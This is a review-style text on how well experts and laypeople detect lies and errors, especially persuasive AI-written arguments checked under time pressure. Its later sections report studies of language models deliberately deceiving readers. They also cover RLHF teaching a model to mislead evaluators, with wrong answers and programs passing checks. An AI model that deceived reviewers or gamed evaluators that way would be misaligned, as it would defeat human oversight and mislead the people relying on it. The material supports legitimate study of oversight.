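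Kahneman and Klein agree that skilled intuition is a kind of recognition, in which something in the situation reminds the expert of what she has learned about similar ones. This can work only if the situation contains valid cues, which are features reliably connected with the outcome. The expert must also have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and nursing sick babies meet both conditions fairly well, but predicting share prices does not. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease.

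They also agree that confidence is a poor guide, because an intuition based on skill feels the same as one that isn't. Confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, even if the information is bad. This is a problem for anyone judging deceptive reasoning, since a competent deceiver makes sure the story fits together.

Experts can be skilled at only some parts of their job. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

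Neither condition concerns deadlines, but Klein's account of the fire commanders suggests that a very tight deadline would leave experts with their first idea and no time to check it. Commanders recognise a fire in a moment, but imagining how a plan will go is deliberate and takes longer. How much the missing check matters depends on how good their first ideas are.

### Police officers and other professional lie catchers

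Police officers, judges and psychiatrists spend years listening to people who may have reasons to lie. Bond and DePaulo found 20 comparisons in which people from such professions and people outside them judged whether the same messages were lies. The professionals did slightly worse, by 0.025 of a standard deviation. The margin of error runs from about 0.1 worse to 0.06 better, so any advantage would be too small to be useful.

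Across all the collected studies, including those that tested only one kind of judge, professionals were right 54.5% of the time and others 53.3%. Adjusting for differences between the experiments reduced that gap to half a point. Professionals were also a little more sceptical, calling 52% of messages truthful compared with 56% for others. These averages imply an acceptance threshold (c) of about −0.06 for professionals and −0.14 for others. Experience may therefore make people slightly harder to convince, though the difference in scepticism was smaller and not reliable when both groups judged the same messages.

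Another 2006 meta-analysis, by Aamodt and Custer, also found that professionals were little better than other people at detecting lies, with average accuracy of 55.5% and 54.2%. More experienced judges were, if anything, slightly less accurate (a correlation of −0.08), and confident judges were no more accurate than hesitant ones. In 2002, Meissner and Kassin had reported that training and experience made investigators more likely to call people liars but no better at telling lies from truth. They had only a handful of studies, and some other researchers have found no such bias.

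A detective could reasonably object that these tests, with their short messages and immediate verdicts, don't let her ask more questions, look for witnesses or compare the story with the evidence, as she can at work. Bond and DePaulo have the same reservation about the research. But the objection implies that her skill lies in gathering evidence, which a deadline would prevent, and she has no clear advantage at reading a speaker's manner.

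Kahneman and Klein's conditions help explain why years of practice add so little. The cues to lying are weak, and feedback is slow and patchy. An officer who believes a liar will often drop the matter and never find out. When she does find out, it is usually so much later that she may have forgotten the hesitation or odd phrase she could have learned from. Disbelieving an honest person can be worse, because if she presses him, he may become nervous, and his nervousness will seem to prove her right.

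Liars also adapt. Bond and DePaulo point out that liars who can choose where to lie should do so where people are most trusting. A fraudster who finds out what investigators look for can stop doing it, whereas a fire behaves the same way however well commanders learn to read it.

### Are there a few exceptional lie detectors?

A group with a poor average could still include a few very good judges, whom some researchers have called "wizards". *A Few Can Catch a Liar* reports that two law-enforcement groups and a selected group of clinical psychologists were highly accurate at judging from videotape whether people were lying about their opinions. The researchers concluded that lying shows in people's behaviour and that some professionals can see it as it happens.

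Skill is hard to tell from luck. Suppose that 200 people each judge 20 statements, and that everyone's true accuracy is 54%. About three of them will still get 16 or more right, a score of at least 80%. If the researchers stop there, those three will seem exceptionally skilled. On a second test of the same length, each would have only about a 1.5% chance of scoring that high again.

Gary Bond (2008), in *Deception Detection Expertise*, showed students and law-enforcement staff videotaped statements by paroled felons and retested the best judges. He identified two experts, both correctional officers, who were more than 80% accurate in the first assessment and remained accurate in the second. Their repeated accuracy is better evidence of expertise than a single high score, but it concerns only two people.

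Bond and DePaulo reported in 2008 that judges' scores vary no more than chance would produce, and that no known trait reliably predicts who will do well. Wright et al. accept this reading but argue that it applies only to the kinds of test researchers have used so far. They could be right, since a test in which most speakers give nothing away can't show much difference between judges. Even so, an organisation that wanted to use skilled judges would have to test many employees repeatedly to find one or two, and it still wouldn't know whether their skill carried over to written arguments.

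### What training adds

A course might provide good feedback when working life doesn't. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained people with an untrained control group. Training improved accuracy by an average of 0.33 standard deviations, which put the typical trainee ahead of about 63% of untrained people. The results depended on what the courses taught.

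| Content of the training | Studies | Average improvement (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on whether each verdict was right | 4 | 0.19 |
| Cues in body language or voice | 10 | 0.28 |
| A mixture of approaches | 9 | 0.34 |
| Cues in what the speaker says | 7 | 0.65 |

The small benefit from feedback suggests that quick and clear feedback isn't enough when there are few good cues to learn. But these courses were short compared with a career. In the studies that reported course length, half of the courses lasted 30 minutes or less, and those of 20 minutes or less had no measurable benefit.

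Only 11 of the studies scored lies and truths separately. In those, training improved people's accuracy on lies by 0.42 of a standard deviation and on truths by only 0.06, which could be chance. This means that people got better at telling lies from truths and also became somewhat more inclined to judge statements as lies. Training in signs of honesty made people much better at recognising truths (0.78, from four studies), while training in signs of lying did not improve their accuracy on truths.

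The overall figure is probably too high. The average improvement was 0.37 in published studies and 0.20 in unpublished ones, which suggests that studies finding smaller improvements were less likely to be published. It is also hard to tell whether trainees improved more because they learned verbal cues or because they were taught to recognise honesty, since every course that taught people to recognise honesty used verbal cues. Most of the trainees were students, so the analysis provides little evidence about whether a course would help an experienced officer.

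Training people to detect lies quickly from facial expressions has worked poorly. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 90 people to a course on recognising very brief facial expressions, a bogus course or no course, then had them all judge five videos. The real course did not improve lie detection. Five videos are too few to measure any one person's ability, but the result fits the weak effect of body-language training in general.

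The better-supported courses teach people to examine what was said, for example whether an account is detailed and logically structured. People can do this with a transcript and enough time to read it. Hauch and colleagues did not compare hurried trainees with unhurried ones, so it isn't known how much the training would help under a deadline. The same is unknown for the single-cue method.

### Experts checking proofs, papers and code

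Experts should be better at detecting flawed arguments than at detecting lies, because the evidence needed to judge an argument is on the page. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, asked 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students to judge six short proofs, three of which contained clear mistakes, while a camera recorded their eye movements. The mathematicians reliably rejected all three flawed proofs, but the students did not.

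The mathematicians and the students both spent about two minutes on each proof, but they used the time differently. Students spent 55% of it looking at formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians, who gave more attention to the words that connect one step to the next. The mathematicians also moved back and forth more between neighbouring lines, apparently to work out what justified each step. The flaw in the liver argument is in how one step connects to the next, and a reader who concentrates on the enzyme figures could easily miss it.

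Mathematicians' eye movements suggest that they don't skim a proof for its general idea before checking the details, though they often say they do. In one large survey, 92% said they commonly skimmed proofs in respected journals this way. In Inglis and Alcock's experiment, mathematicians first looked at the last line of a proof about halfway through their reading time, so they seem to have worked down the page from the start. These proofs were short, and people might skim longer ones. But *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, which tracked experts' eye movements through whole research papers, found no evidence of skimming either.

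Under a thirty-second limit, many of these mathematicians would not have reached the end of the proof. They might adapt by going straight to the suspicious step, but nothing in their normal reading suggests that they already do this. Their success with the flawed proofs came from careful checking, which takes time.

They also disagreed about the proofs without clear mistakes, splitting six to six on one of them. Some may have overlooked a problem, or they may have had different standards for how much a proof can leave unsaid. Inglis and other colleagues tested this in 2013 by asking 109 mathematicians to judge a short calculus proof. The mathematicians again disagreed widely, and most of those who had accepted the proof still accepted it after hearing another mathematician's objection. This suggests different standards more than oversight. Such differences also make expert accuracy harder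 to measure, because researchers can count false acceptances only if they know which items are bad.

Peer reviewers of scientific papers usually have days or weeks, and they still miss many errors. In 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues reported an experiment with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They sent each reviewer three papers with nine major errors planted in each. Reviewers reported an average of 2.6 of the nine in the first paper and 3.0 in the third. Training between papers made little difference. Reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than those who didn't. Some of them may have stopped listing problems once they had enough to reject the paper, so the averages probably understate what reviewers noticed.

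Even so, many of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection had missed serious flaws. Peer review doesn't meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions very well. A reviewer may eventually see the editor's decision and the other reviews, but nobody gives her a list of the errors she missed.

Programmers get better feedback, at least about some kinds of error. They know at once that something is wrong when a program crashes, but a security hole may go unnoticed for years. If Kahneman and Klein are right, programmers should be better at spotting ordinary bugs than security holes. In 2021, Larissa Braz and colleagues asked 146 people, most with at least three years' professional experience, to review code that failed to check its input safely, a common and well-understood security weakness. Many found it only after a warning that the code contained a vulnerability, and 60 still missed it after the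 warning.

In a later experiment by the same group, asking reviewers to pay attention to security made them far more likely to find a vulnerability. Many reviewers evidently had the knowledge but weren't using it. Such an instruction could also help reviewers who are short of time, since it takes almost no time to read. But it helps only if somebody knows in advance what kind of flaw to look for, and a deceptive writer would try to choose a different kind.

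### Experts against the clock

The most direct evidence on experts and deadlines comes from a 2013 study by Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston. They asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations such as "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Trees produce oxygen and animals breathe it, but that is not why trees produce it. Some scientists had about three seconds for each explanation, while others had no time limit.

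The hurried scientists accepted more of these false explanations than the unhurried ones, but remained accurate on other statements included as a check. Hurried students and members of the public also accepted more than their unhurried peers. The scientists accepted fewer than the other groups even under the deadline, but their training did not protect them from its effect. Scientific training may not explain their advantage either, because scholars in the humanities did about as well in a second study.

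Kelemen and her colleagues think that people, including scientists, explain nature in terms of purpose by default and need effort to stop themselves. Readers with only three seconds may instead check that the two facts are true and pay little attention to the words "so that". Either way, the scientists knew enough to reject the explanation but failed to use what they knew in time. Readers could easily make the same mistake with the liver argument, because its separate facts may all be right.

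Chess is a fairer test of intuition at its best because it meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions almost perfectly. The rules are fixed, and players soon see the consequences of a bad move. By one estimate, masters recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces. In 2012, Jerad Moxley and colleagues gave players of different strengths tactical problems with a clear best move, and used a chess program to compare each player's first idea with their final choice. Stronger players had better first ideas, but thinking longer improved the choices of strong and weaker players alike, on both easy and hard problems.

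Moxley and colleagues did not impose a short deadline, and a player who knows she has only ten seconds may search differently from one who is just beginning to think. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that experts gain nothing from more time, since they can improve on their first ideas even though those are already better than other people's.

Neither experiment involved deliberate deception. Together with the work on proofs, they suggest that under a deadline an expert can still catch errors she recognises but misses many that she would have to work out. A liver specialist may recognise the bad inference within seconds, because she will often have seen later tests show that a patient's raised enzyme level had some other cause. If the error instead lay in an unfamiliar combination of premises, she would have to check them against one another, as the mathematicians did, and thirty seconds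 might not be enough.

Kahneman and Klein note that good physicians can often sense that a case fits no familiar pattern and needs a slower search for the diagnosis. A hurried specialist could use that feeling to set an argument aside, if the hospital lets her. The feeling would not help much against a plausible but invented laboratory result, and she won't learn that she accepted one unless someone later checks the record.

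## Whether persuasive AI text still carries signs of its errors

If the liver argument came from a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead of a doctor, the reviewer would probably have fewer signs of error to go on. A language model can write a fluent, detailed paragraph in favour of almost anything. A human liar has to invent details and keep them consistent, and may hesitate or stay vague, while someone out of their depth often writes badly.

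AI text can be wrong because the model made a mistake or because someone told it to argue for something false. Researchers have studied both cases, mostly with models much weaker than today's best.

### Detail, length and hesitation

The most useful sign that a person is lying in writing is a lack of detail. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) tested whether this sign remains after a language model rewords the lie. The researchers used 505 autobiographical stories, about half of them invented, and had a model reword the invented ones.

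In the first study, 981 people judged the stories. Those who rated how deceptive each story was could not tell true from false even in the original versions, so they had no accuracy to lose when the stories were reworded. Those who rated only how detailed each story was did a little better. They rated true stories 0.30 standard deviations more detailed than the original false ones, but not reliably more detailed than the reworded false ones.

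In a second study, 302 people rated false stories as detailed as true ones when the model had reworded the false ones to convince human readers, even though these were about a third shorter. When the model had reworded them to fool a computer program, true stories again scored higher, by 0.36. The detail rule therefore seems to fail mainly when the writer is trying to deceive human readers.

Length can mislead readers even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people, most of whom knew little about the subjects, to judge from a model's explanations how likely its answers were to be right. In the first experiment, their confidence ratings corresponded to a d′ of about 0.3, not much better than the 0.24 that Bond and DePaulo found for detecting lies. The models' own probabilities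 for their answers corresponded to a d′ of about 1, so the explanations conveyed little of the models' information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

The second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long ones, typically between 64 and 115 words, made people more confident than short ones of 24 to 34 words, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An opening such as "I am not sure" made people much less confident. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, probably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the correct one. Such wording could still help a reviewer who only has to accept or reject an answer.

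Models may also hedge more when arguing for something false. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), language models exchanged messages about four claims. Messages on the wrong side contained three to eighteen times as many hedges as those on the right side, though both averaged about 60 words. But for three of the claims, wrong messages averaged fewer than one hedge for every two messages, so a reader who saw only one message would often have found no hedges. It is also unknown whether human readers would notice the difference. A writer could remove the sign by telling the model to sound certain, as Steyvers and colleagues did for some of their explanations.

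### What explanations do to readers

In practice, an explanation often just makes a reviewer more willing to accept an answer, though it should help her if it lets her see where the reasoning goes wrong. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a few facts about the person and a model's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

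Explanations didn't change people's accuracy, but people followed the model's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than with none. An exploratory analysis suggested that this increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. People learned after every decision whether they had been right, so a lack of feedback can't explain why their accuracy didn't improve. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people's decisions but had less effect than the neutral ones on how often people followed the model, perhaps because the exaggerated language put them off.

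*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations and source links. Each of the 308 participants answered eight factual questions with help from a model that was right half the time. The table shows how often participants' answers matched the model's, with d′ and c calculated from those averages.

| What the model gave | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ | c |
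|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

d′ measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. It was negative here because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept an answer, right or wrong. Sources helped people tell the two apart, but only slightly better than guessing.

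Deliberately deceptive explanations can be more persuasive than honest ones. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their ratings. The verdicts came from GPT-3, an early model, and about half were deceptive. For news headlines, deceptive verdicts with explanations changed people's ratings by 0.40 points more than honest ones did when the headline was true, and by 0.29 points more when it was false. This may be partly because people who already had the right answer had little room to move towards it.

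Adding an explanation to a deceptive verdict raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Doing well on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem did not reliably protect people. Those who said they knew more about a topic were, if anything, more inclined to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation.

The study also used trivia, but the results above come only from the headlines. One of the published trivia examples is mislabelled as deceptive, although it correctly explains that an aircraft's black box is painted orange.

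### Learning from an assistant's record

If the text shows few signs of its errors, people might still learn from experience which assistants to trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each. In the first experiment, the conversations averaged just over a minute.

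The advisor was a language model, except in part of the fourth experiment, and it argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth and last conversation, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The table gives the percentage of participants who then switched to the advisor's answer.

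| Experiment | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Last question | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | One they were unsure of | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | One they were unsure of | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, with feedback | Yes | One they had right and were sure of | 67% | not tested | 21% |
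| 3, without feedback | No | One they had right and were sure of | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI advisor | Yes | One they were sure of, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human advisor | Yes | One they were sure of, right or wrong | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In the third experiment, the advisor always argued for a falsehood in the last conversation, even if it had been right until then. Without feedback, an advisor that had been wrong every time persuaded 48% of people, compared with 38% for one that had been right every time, a difference that could easily be chance. With feedback, the bad advisor persuaded only 21%, because people had learned to discount it, but the good one persuaded 67%. Those people gave up correct answers that they had been about 95% sure of on average.

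Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisors starts high and that people lose it when they learn of errors. This fits the second experiment, where people without feedback believed every advisor about 90% of the time. But in the third experiment, which assigned feedback at random, the advisor with a perfect record was much more persuasive when people knew its record (67%) than when they didn't (38%). A good record seems to build trust too, so errors from a usually accurate assistant may do more damage.

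When people were unsure of the answer, even an advisor's repeated failures had a limited effect. In the first experiment, 61% switched to the answer of an advisor they knew had been wrong four times in a row. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

People without feedback caught some of the false arguments. In the early conversations of the second experiment, where they were surer of their answers, they accepted 53% of the false answers from an always-wrong advisor and 83% of the true answers from an always-right one. But they apparently didn't conclude that the always-wrong advisor was unreliable, since they trusted it as much as any other in the last conversation.

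When people realised that an advisor was often wrong, they couldn't tell why. In the first experiment, people with the always-wrong advisor rated two explanations about equally likely: that the advisor had made mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale). A reviewer in the same position might mistake deliberate deception for honest errors.

The advisor's arguments had a clear effect. In the third experiment, 42% of people who had a conversation with the advisor switched, compared with 17% of those who got only a one-line message giving the advisor's answer. Across all conversations in the fourth experiment, people agreed with language models 83% of the time and with human advisors 65% of the time. Across the first three experiments, people who enjoyed thinking hard were slightly more resistant, but those who rated themselves more expert in the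 subject were not.

Participants had no reward for accuracy and nothing at stake, so they may have been easier to persuade than a hospital reviewer would be. But they got better feedback than a reviewer usually does, since it was immediate and always correct.

### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

Readers might also have some protection if arguments for the truth tend to be more convincing. Jones and colleagues cite 2023 work by Julian Michael and colleagues and 2024 work by Akbir Khan and colleagues as evidence that truth has this advantage in structured debate. But in Khan's study, the advantage shrank when a judge's only advisor was a more skilful persuader.

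The four experiments give mixed results. When people were unsure of their answers, language models were about as persuasive arguing for false claims as for true ones. In the fourth experiment, where people were sure of their answers, human advisors won agreement 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. Language models won agreement 78% and 63% of the time. This is weaker evidence that arguing for the truth gives models an advantage, but the experiment couldn't show that the advantage really differed between models and humans.

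Jones and colleagues pooled conversations from all four experiments and estimated that the models' advantage was about 1 percentage point when listeners were 50% confident in their original answer and about 17 points when they were 90% confident. Most of this difference came from people who were confident and right, because they were harder to talk out of their answers. Confidence was a poor sign of knowledge on these questions, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

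The advantage may not depend on truth. A language model's own answer is usually the correct one, so models may simply be better at defending their own answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) tested models on subjective questions, which have no right answer. The models were more persuasive when defending positions they already favoured, although judges comparing arguments side by side tended to rate the arguments against those positions as better. The paper suggests that models may write longer and more elaborate arguments when they argue against their own view, which makes those arguments look better.

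Human advisors showed a similar pattern. They were least successful when they argued for a false answer after originally giving the true one, winning agreement 26% of the time in the last conversation. They succeeded 43% of the time when the false answer was the one they had originally given.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should offer some protection against a model told to lie, but none against a mistaken one. A mistaken model argues for the answer it favours, so any benefit from doing so would help the false answer.

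### Signs that still help

Contradictions are one sign of error that readers can spot without outside information. Kim and colleagues found them in three of their twelve explanations for wrong answers. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still accepted the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it did not. The researchers didn't plant the contradictions, so those three questions may also have differed in other ways.

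Bad logic can also reveal that an explanation is deceptive. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less when the verdict didn't follow from the explanation. One explanation supported a headline about an event called "Abort-a-Palooza" by describing a bus tour with a different name.

Readers may also look less closely as their task gets harder. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators judge answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features such as fluency. The rating forms also changed between rounds, so the denser tasks may not have been the only cause.

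A false argument often contains a specific claim that someone could check. Jones and colleagues had an AI system label features of their 3,563 conversations. According to its labels, language models made at least one false statement in 94% of the conversations where they argued for a wrong answer, compared with 7% when they argued for a right one. Models and people almost never relied on statements that were true but misleading. A reviewer who could check every claim would therefore have caught most of the models' arguments for wrong answers.

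But a single false detail doesn't prove the conclusion wrong. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real billiard ball. Models arguing for the right answer repeatedly and greatly overstated how tall Mount Everest would be at that scale.

Models sometimes admitted that the answer they were defending was wrong, but this sign of error may be disappearing. Across all the experiments, it appeared in 8% of conversations where a model argued for a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 where a model argued for the truth. Nearly half of these admissions involved one question, which asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, and models told to argue for day 5 gave up more than half the time. GPT-5, the newer of the two models, never gave up in 702 conversations. The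 researchers had removed the questions that caused the most trouble, but on the remaining ones the older model had still given up in 4.6% of its arguments for false answers.

Outside sources help if people open them. In Kim's experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the model was wrong and gave sources, people who opened at least one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, and they spent 2.1 minutes on each question, compared with 1.1 for the others. The links here were real and mostly accurate, but language models sometimes cite sources that don't exist or don't support the claim.

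The most useful link for the liver argument would be to data on how often people without the disease have a raised level, a figure the writer left out.

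## Experiments on people checking AI answers with limited time or attention

Most experiments on checking AI answers give everyone the same limited time, so they measure how well people do under a time limit but not how much the limit hurts their performance. Only a few compare people who are rushed with people who aren't.

### Early experiments with long texts

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested whether people judge better after reading arguments for both sides. They gave 194 online workers two-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with 90 seconds per question, far too little time to read the story. For each question, workers saw the story alone, the story with quotations that paid writers had chosen to support each answer, or the story with those quotations and a short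 argument for each answer. Writers earned a bonus when a worker chose their answer, so those defending a wrong answer had a reason to mislead.

Workers got 63% to 70% of questions right with the story alone, 72% to 74% with the quotations, and 68% to 72% with quotations and arguments, depending on the set of questions. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. In a pilot, accuracy was almost the same with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, though all three may have been too short to make a difference.

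Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave each side a rebuttal, which might expose a bad argument, and allowed five minutes per judgement. The 16 judges, the best half of a larger group, chose the wrong answer 20.4% of the time with arguments and 17.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The rebuttals hardly changed this result. Judges could also decline to answer. As Street would expect, when the payment scheme gave them more reason to decline, wrong choices by judges who had read arguments fell from 20.4% to 13.3%, but right choices also fell, from 72.8% to 60.6%.

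These judges knew that one of the two arguments was wrong, but someone checking a single answer has no such warning. The model may also have learned to sound right. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that people, or a program imitating them, would rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after this training. In the study, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge a program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

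| Task | What the training rewarded | Time allowed | False acceptance before training | False acceptance after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Answers like those that earlier judges had believed | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Answers like those that chatbot users had preferred | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

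Training raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the outputs more correct. Evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging, so they can't have applied a laxer standard to the trained one. The trained model's wrong answers were more convincing. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which readers noticed easily. After training, its arguments were more consistent. Its wrong programs could also pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first.

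When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often, so rewarding approval seems to be the cause. The experiment doesn't show how much the time limits contributed, because nobody judged the same outputs without a limit. The models were also small, even for 2024.

Later studies have found more favorable results for opposing arguments. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, report that judges in Michael's and Khan's debate experiments did better than judges who heard a single adviser. But that adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a good model is usually right, which makes it harder to improve on. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which such a method helped human judges do better than hearing a leading model argue for its own answer.

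### Checking a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which people knew that a language model was right most of the time but not always. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. They answered alone, then questioned the model and could change their answers. They typically spent about seven minutes on each question. The model answered three of the four questions correctly.

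Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every answer. Judging by the published figures, people agreed with about 82% of the model's right answers and 62% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6 and an acceptance threshold of about −0.6. A strong bias towards accepting makes sense when the model is right three times out of four, but it led people to accept most of the model's errors.

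People resisted a wrong answer in 72 cases. In 20 of these, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation, so they had little to resist. In 40 others, they caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by combining its replies to different questions, or did both. That method would work less well on a model that gives consistent answers.

Half of the participants read arguments for both answers before their conversation with the model. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. They did clearly better on the questions that the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general. Because the model was right on most questions, this made their stated confidence a slightly worse guide to whether they were right.

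The second study gave people internet access and much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Research made people more confident in its right answers and, to a lesser extent, in its wrong ones. The same happened in a later group that earned $15 for every correct answer. Some participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look up, but it did not make them more accurate. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to be useful.

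Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour information that supports their existing beliefs. Participants may have become more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. But some of the evidence online may also have been misleading, or too hard for a layperson to interpret. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and averaged 73%, almost the same as the main groups. If these ten did no better on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, its answers can't have misled the main groups.

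Scores varied much more among the ten people who did not see GPT-4's answers. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who did see the answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Scores in the main groups clustered around 74%, as would be expected if most people were following GPT-4's answers. Seeing the answer may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the best, although ten people are too few to be sure.

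### Comparing hurried and unhurried people

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, varied both time pressure and when the advice arrived. In their main test, 316 people spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less effective one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw a 60-second countdown for each alien but could continue after it reached zero.

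The table gives each result without the timer and then with it. "Bad advice" includes the less effective medicines, which earned half a point.

| When the advice came | Seconds per alien | Average score | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 86, then 44 | 66%, then 51% | not applicable |
| Before the person's own answer | 76, then 41 | 77%, then 74% | 41%, then 59% |
| After the person's own answer | 79, then 55 | 79%, then 76% | 36%, then 44% |

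Under time pressure, people followed much more bad advice if they saw it before answering. The increase was smaller and less certain if they had already given their own answer. Scores fell by only three points in both groups, compared with 15 for people who had no advice. Hurried people judge badly on their own, so a mostly reliable adviser helps them more. The small drop in scores is less reassuring for a hospital that cares mainly about how often people accept wrong advice.

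People may also keep rushing after time pressure ends. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed five-minute blocks. After their first timed block, they stayed fast even in untimed ones, and time pressure made no reliable difference to how much bad advice they followed. If reviewers behave the same way, giving them a few minutes for an occasional hard case may not restore the care they would have taken before they learned to hurry.

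*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how time pressure affects experts. Twenty-eight people who worked in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

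The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic tests. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate when the AI estimate was also wrong. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong alone gave a correct estimate when the AI estimate was also correct. Because the 560 include judgements in which the AI estimate was correct, the share of correct judgements overturned must have been higher than 7% among cases where an expert who had been right alone saw a wrong AI estimate.

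These reversals were equally common with and without the time limit, at 19 of 280 judgements in each condition, but with so few cases the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase. The errors in these cases were larger under the time limit, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the truth instead of 19.4, but this comparison also rests on few cases, and the errors varied widely.

The evidence that experts leaned more on the AI estimate when hurried is better. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance by comparing how far the final estimate was from the expert's own and from the AI system's:

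reliance = |final − own| / (|final − own| + |final − AI|)

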